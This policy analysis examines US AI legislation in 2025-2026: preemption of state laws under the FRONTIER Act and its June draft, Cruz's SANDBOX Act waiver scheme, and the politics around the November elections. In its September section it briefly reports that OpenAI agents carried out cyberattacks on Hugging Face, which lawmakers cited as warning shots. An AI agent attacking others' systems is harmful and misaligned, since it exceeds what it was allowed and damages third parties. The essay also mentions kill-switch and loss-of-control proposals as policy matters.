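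Complying with the existing patchwork of state laws is not very expensive for frontier developers. Bullock describes the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois as "substantially identical", so a company can probably use much of the same safety framework in all three. If it reports every incident within New York's 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. Most frontier developers are also large companies that can afford lawyers. AB 2013 is a greater concern for startups because it has no size threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would probably leave it in force.

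The worry about costs is more convincing for future laws. Illinois's audit law passed almost unanimously, and Fortune (2026) reported that similar laws are expected in other states. If ten states each set their own qualifications for auditors, a developer might have to pay for several audits of the same model.

Another argument is that AI models cross state lines. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it nationwide, and training a separate version for Illinois would be wasteful. This is a good reason for Congress to regulate AI development, but not proof that Congress must stop states from adding to the federal rules. Whether Congress should stop them depends on how much the additional state rules would cost and how much safety they would provide.

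National markets also give large states influence beyond their borders. When a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with California law, people in Ohio can read it, and a change it makes to a model for California may affect every user. Ohio's voters have no say in California's legislature. On frontier safety, however, the sponsors evidently liked California's policy. Bullock points out that the June draft took some transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Ohio voters' lack of a say is a stronger objection where states disagree about the policy itself, as they do over algorithmic bias.

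Finally, supporters argue that a national rule need not depend entirely on federal enforcement, because both House texts let state attorneys general sue developers too. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan calls this "cooperative federalism" and argues that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". That is true of lawsuits, because a state could sue if the US Attorney General ignored a violation.

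But the states would be enforcing federal rules, and they could not strengthen them if the Commerce Department made them too weak. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Trahan's office cites the Clean Air Act as a precedent for shared enforcement, but that law lets states set stricter limits for many sources of pollution, such as power plants, so it is a better precedent for a federal minimum standard.

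### The objection to a federal ceiling

Roll Call (2026) reported Carson's objection that the June draft would turn a state floor into a federal ceiling. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, made the same objection in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. States can now copy SB 53 and add to it, as Illinois did with its audits. Under a federal ceiling, Congress would have to pass each improvement, and it has had much more trouble agreeing on AI laws than the states have.

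In response, the office of Trahan, one of the sponsors, argued that the three-year sunset would force Congress to stay involved and consider new technology and court decisions. It also emphasized how much power states would keep, including through their laws on civil rights, consumer privacy, workplace protections and product liability.

The three-year sunset would have limited the damage from a bad deal, but three years is a long time in AI policy. Bullock worried most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the dangers may be clearer. The draft's independent audit system would also have expired after three years, so unless Congress acted, states would have regained their powers on the day federal audits ended.

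The FRONTIER Act's ban has no sunset, so the sponsors can no longer reply that the ban is temporary. Carson objected that it would restrict the states permanently. He also pointed out that the ban would take effect immediately, while the market for private verification would take years to develop. The federal duty to publish a safety framework would start a year after enactment, so if the bill displaces SB 53, California's requirement would end before the federal one began.

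The sponsors' other reply is stronger for the July bill than for the June draft, because the bill would block fewer laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that promotes independent AI audits, had criticized the draft but welcomed the FRONTIER Act's "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The July bill would take power from the states over fewer subjects than the draft, but it no longer sets a date for returning that power.

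### Narrower preemption with stronger federal powers

Bullock called the June draft's federal safety rules the best anyone had proposed, but he thought the draft would do more harm than good because it would block too many state laws. He proposed preempting state laws one issue at a time. Congress could replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal rules on the same subjects, and leave other state laws alone.

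Bullock does not think state laws are good enough on their own. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Developers will choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be lenient. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that Bullock considers cursory. A federal agency with expert staff could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks.

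Federal officials also need clear emergency powers. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock argues that the government had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. He also wanted the draft to protect employees who report serious dangers that break no law, and to give officials a clear way to act when a developer ignores its auditor's advice.

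The FRONTIER Act adopts much of this approach. It limits preemption largely to subjects the federal rules cover and creates a formal process for emergency orders. But it drops the draft's whistleblower protections instead of strengthening them and leaves the problem of ignored advice to Trahan's proposed corrective orders.

### What a true floor would give up

A true floor would guarantee a minimum level of safety everywhere and let states experiment with stricter rules, but it would not give developers a single set of rules. If one state required incident reports within 48 hours and another within 24, a company could meet both deadlines by reporting within 24. But it could not comply with both states if one required it to publish the details of a dangerous-capability test and the other required it to keep them secret for security reasons.

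Even compatible rules could create a lot of work for developers if each state required its own forms, auditors and tests. The strictest state would also often set the standard for the whole country, which supporters of a national rule want to prevent. Congress could reduce the work by making some procedures uniform, such as the form and deadline for incident reports, while letting states require stronger safeguards. Developers still would not know what safeguards the next state might require.

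## Cruz's SANDBOX Act and the search for votes

While the House bills combine relief from some state laws with new federal duties, Ted Cruz began in the Senate with relief from federal rules. On 10 September 2025, ten weeks after the Senate deleted the moratorium, he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations that delay an AI product. Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, called Cruz perhaps the most influential senator on AI. Besides chairing the Commerce Committee, he had guided the only major AI bill Congress had passed since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

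### What a company could ask for

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would give the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) a year to set up a regulatory sandbox. A company could apply if it fell under federal jurisdiction and had a US business or planned to start one. The bill covers any product, business model or production method that uses AI, including products that use it only "in part", so companies that don't develop AI, such as a hospital chain or a car factory, could apply.

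The bill would let the director and the agencies waive or modify agency rules, including guidance documents and bulletins, but not acts of Congress. They could waive even a rule that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write, which weakens that limit.

An applicant would have to name each rule it wants to escape, explain why, and argue that the benefits of its plan outweigh the risks. The bill counts benefits generously. They include jobs, innovation and greater efficiency in the applicant's own business. It defines the risks that the agency must weigh more narrowly:

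- risks likely to injure or kill people or seriously damage their health
- "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets
- unfair or deceptive trade practices.

A customer's losses from bad automated financial advice might not count as physical harm to assets. A hiring tool's bias against older applicants would count only if the agency considered it an unfair or deceptive practice.

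### A medical example

Suppose the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared a company's software for flagging possible tumors on chest X-rays. The company wants to retrain the model every week on new scans. FDA regulations generally require a new submission before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The agency can approve some planned updates in advance, but suppose it would not approve these. The company asks OSTP to waive the submission requirement and promises to test each new version on 5,000 scans before hospitals use it.

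OSTP has 14 days to send the application to the FDA, which must seek outside advice and decide within 90 days. The FDA can ask for one 30-day extension. If it misses the deadline, the director presumes it has no objection, so an agency with too few reviewers could lose its say over its own rule.

If the FDA refuses because the test set contains too few scans of children, it must explain what harm could result, how likely that harm is, and why approving part of the request would not work. If it recommends a remedy, such as adding more children's scans, the company gets 60 days to revise its application and the FDA gets up to 60 more to review it.

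The company could also appeal to the OSTP director, who would have 60 days to decide whether it had answered the FDA's concerns. If the director decided it had, he or she could approve the waiver over the FDA's objection. This is the bill's most important transfer of power, because a White House policy office could overrule the agency that employs the medical reviewers. The waiver would take effect only once the company had a written agreement with both the director and the head of the FDA. The bill does not specify what happens if the head of the FDA loses the appeal and then refuses to sign.

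Once the waiver starts, the company must warn the public that its software is being tested and may not work as intended. If any patient is harmed, the company must report it within 72 hours. The FDA cannot punish the company for breaking the waived rule as long as the company keeps to the agreement, but patients can still sue for actual damages.

The director can revoke the waiver if the company breaks the agreement and fails to correct the problem, normally within 30 days. The bill gives no other ground for revocation. If the software began to miss tumors while the company was still following the agreement, the director would have no clear power to end the waiver early. The FDA would have to foresee this and include a stopping condition in the agreement.

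A company could renew its two-year waiver four times, for a total of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was violating its agreement. The program would end 12 years after it began.

### From a waiver to repeal

The OSTP director could also apply for a waiver without a company's request if the director thought the waiver would advance AI. Once it was approved, any company could apply to use it. If an agency refused the application, the director would write a response to the agency's objections and then decide whether that response was good enough.

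Each year, around the start of May, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. The list could also include rules the director wanted to repeal "for any reason". Congress could approve some or all of the changes by joint resolution within 60 legislative days. A committee that did not act on the resolution within ten legislative days would lose control of it, and the House would debate it for at most two hours. Senators could not filibuster the motion to take it up, but the bill does not limit Senate debate on the resolution itself, so opponents could probably still block the final vote.

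A successful waiver is also limited evidence for repealing a rule, because companies in the sandbox would have volunteered, made specific promises about safety and reported their accidents. The X-ray company might do well without the FDA's rule because its agreement required a test every week. If Congress then repealed the rule, competitors would be free of it without having agreed to weekly tests.

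### State law and Cruz's wider framework

The SANDBOX Act would not preempt state law. Its only mention of the states is an instruction for the director to work with similar state programs, for example by sharing information and accepting joint applications. If a state required hospitals to tell patients that AI had read their X-rays, a federal waiver would leave that duty in place.

Cruz addressed state AI laws in a broader plan that he published with the bill. The SANDBOX Act was the first step under the plan's heading on innovation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. The plan's five headings also included preventing a "patchwork of burdensome AI regulation", as R Street's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* notes. If Congress enacted both parts, a company might avoid a federal rule through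 a waiver and a state rule through preemption.

The main objection to the SANDBOX Act is that the White House could use waivers to reward its allies. The Tech Oversight Project warned that the bill would let the Trump administration "dole out favors to Big Tech companies", according to *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*. A small company without political connections might have to follow a rule that the White House had waived for a large donor.

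Cruz told a Senate hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, according to *Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules*. That is true of statutes and consumer lawsuits, but a waiver excuses its holder from a rule that competitors must obey, so his reply does not answer the complaint about favoritism. A better defense is that the bill would require the director to send Congress an annual report naming every company that received a waiver and including the application materials. Giving agencies the final decision on waivers would answer more of the objection.

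Meta praised Cruz's "thoughtful approach", and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the bill's regulatory flexibility, in statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework*. But Cruz had introduced the bill without a cosponsor, and PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it in mid-2026 as awaiting action in the committee he chairs.

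### Opposition to the June draft

The Great American AI Act had sponsors from both parties but drew objections from both almost at once. On the day Obernolte and Trahan released the draft, a House Democratic commission on AI said it could not support the bill. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), the commission said the text "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not even serve as a basis for talks. Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, had run the 2024 Task Force with Obernolte. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's preemption of state laws.

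Lieu agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, but he thought she had published a bill before building support for it. He stressed that the commission did not speak for the Democratic leadership. The commission was writing its own framework, which he promised to give Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control". Democrats who expected to win the House in November had a reason to wait, because they could then negotiate from a stronger position.

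Among Republicans, Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but not necessarily this draft. He told reporters that he would look for AI legislation from the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman, Guthrie, rather than from Obernolte, who is a member of the committee. In effect, Scalise was waiting for Guthrie to back a bill.

### The September push

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, dropped much of the preemption that Democrats had attacked. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. After OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, some members tried to speed up the process.

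On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a letter from seven Democrats and three Republicans asking House leaders to act at once. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office, quotes the letter, which called the recent incidents "warning shots". Guthrie did not sign it, but Obernolte did, as did Lieu and Valerie Foushee, two of the three leaders of the commission that had rejected the June draft.

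The letter distinguished dozens of AI bills that committees had already approved from newer bipartisan bills that were "ready to be considered". The FRONTIER Act was evidently one of the newer bills. If so, nearly eight weeks after its introduction, neither committee had approved it, despite Guthrie's promise in March to work with Democrats.

Democratic leaders had become friendlier to Trahan's work. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Jeffries cited it that week as an example of what his party was doing on AI, but that preemption still made the measure unpopular with certain Democrats and some safety advocates. The article also said the measure would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, which was true of the June draft but not the July bill. Some of the continuing opposition may therefore have been to a clause the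 sponsors had already dropped.

Support was also split among several proposals. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Beyer and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who also signed the September letter, worked with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, on a separate outline for a SAFE AI Act. Members who wanted Congress to act on AI safety could support any of these without accepting the FRONTIER Act's limits on the states.

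### Trump and the Republican leaders

The larger obstacle was that President Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson did not want new federal restrictions. After leading AI companies warned about the dangers of their own models, Trump called the issue a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had great power over these companies. Johnson thought the industry could "self-regulate" and feared that stopping AI development would give China the lead.

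The FRONTIER Act would not stop AI development in general, so Johnson's point about China applies only weakly. Trump's argument about existing powers is more relevant, since his administration had used export controls against Anthropic in June. The bill's process for emergency orders would also bind the president, and Trump had little reason to want that if he believed he already had enough power.

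These positions made the basic bargain hard to reach. Republican leaders wanted preemption but saw little need for the safety rules that Democrats would demand in return. Many Democrats wanted those rules but did not want to give up state laws to get them.

Companies were less clearly opposed. Representative Trahan's office listed AI safety organizations and unnamed "industry stakeholders" among those endorsing the FRONTIER Act. General support from companies did not produce a majority in Congress.

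### Talks in the Senate

By September Cruz was working on a different, unpublished bill with Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on what appears to be the same draft. Senate negotiators reportedly wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If Cruz accepted those terms, he had moved far from the SANDBOX Act, which would impose no general safety duties on AI developers, and closer to the House sponsors' trade of federal rules for preemption. The Senate terms would give the federal government more power to stop a release than the House sponsors proposed.

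Gold (2026) reported on 11 September, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks. She demanded independent testing and opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. John Barrasso, the Republican whip, did not expect a vote. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, rejected Trump's talk of a hoax but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could later put into law.

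By the end of the month the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated". A committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

### After the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the SANDBOX Act would have to reintroduce them, and Democrats would chair the committees considering them.

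If Democrats win the House, Frank Pallone is the obvious candidate to replace Guthrie as chair, because a party that takes control usually promotes its senior member on each committee. That would put a leading opponent of the 2025 moratorium in charge of the committee that wrote it. He objected then mainly to the lack of federal rules, so his record does not rule out support for a narrow preemption clause attached to strong federal rules.

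In the Senate, AI became an issue in the contest for majority leader between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked both for a plan to regulate AI from their first day. In his letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he called for independent evaluation of AI systems and a possible ban on "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. He also suggested a special Senate committee on AI, but did not mention state laws.

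Van Hollen responded with a plan to pass bipartisan legislation that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold them liable for the risks they create. He also wanted a joint committee on AI. The evaluation requirement resembles the FRONTIER Act's use of independent verification organizations, so at least that part of the House bill has a good chance of surviving in some form.

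Even with control of both chambers, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass an AI law. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans. Cruz, who has spoken of bipartisan talks on AI for 2027, could therefore still matter a great deal after losing his chairmanship.

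Trahan's November revision, which would let states keep stronger rules, should appeal to the Democrats who disliked the earlier bills. It may also lose her Republican votes, because it gives up most of what Scalise and other Republicans wanted from a federal law. Athena Smith and two co-authors suggest in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Trahan's proposal would likewise set a federal minimum and leave the patchwork in place.
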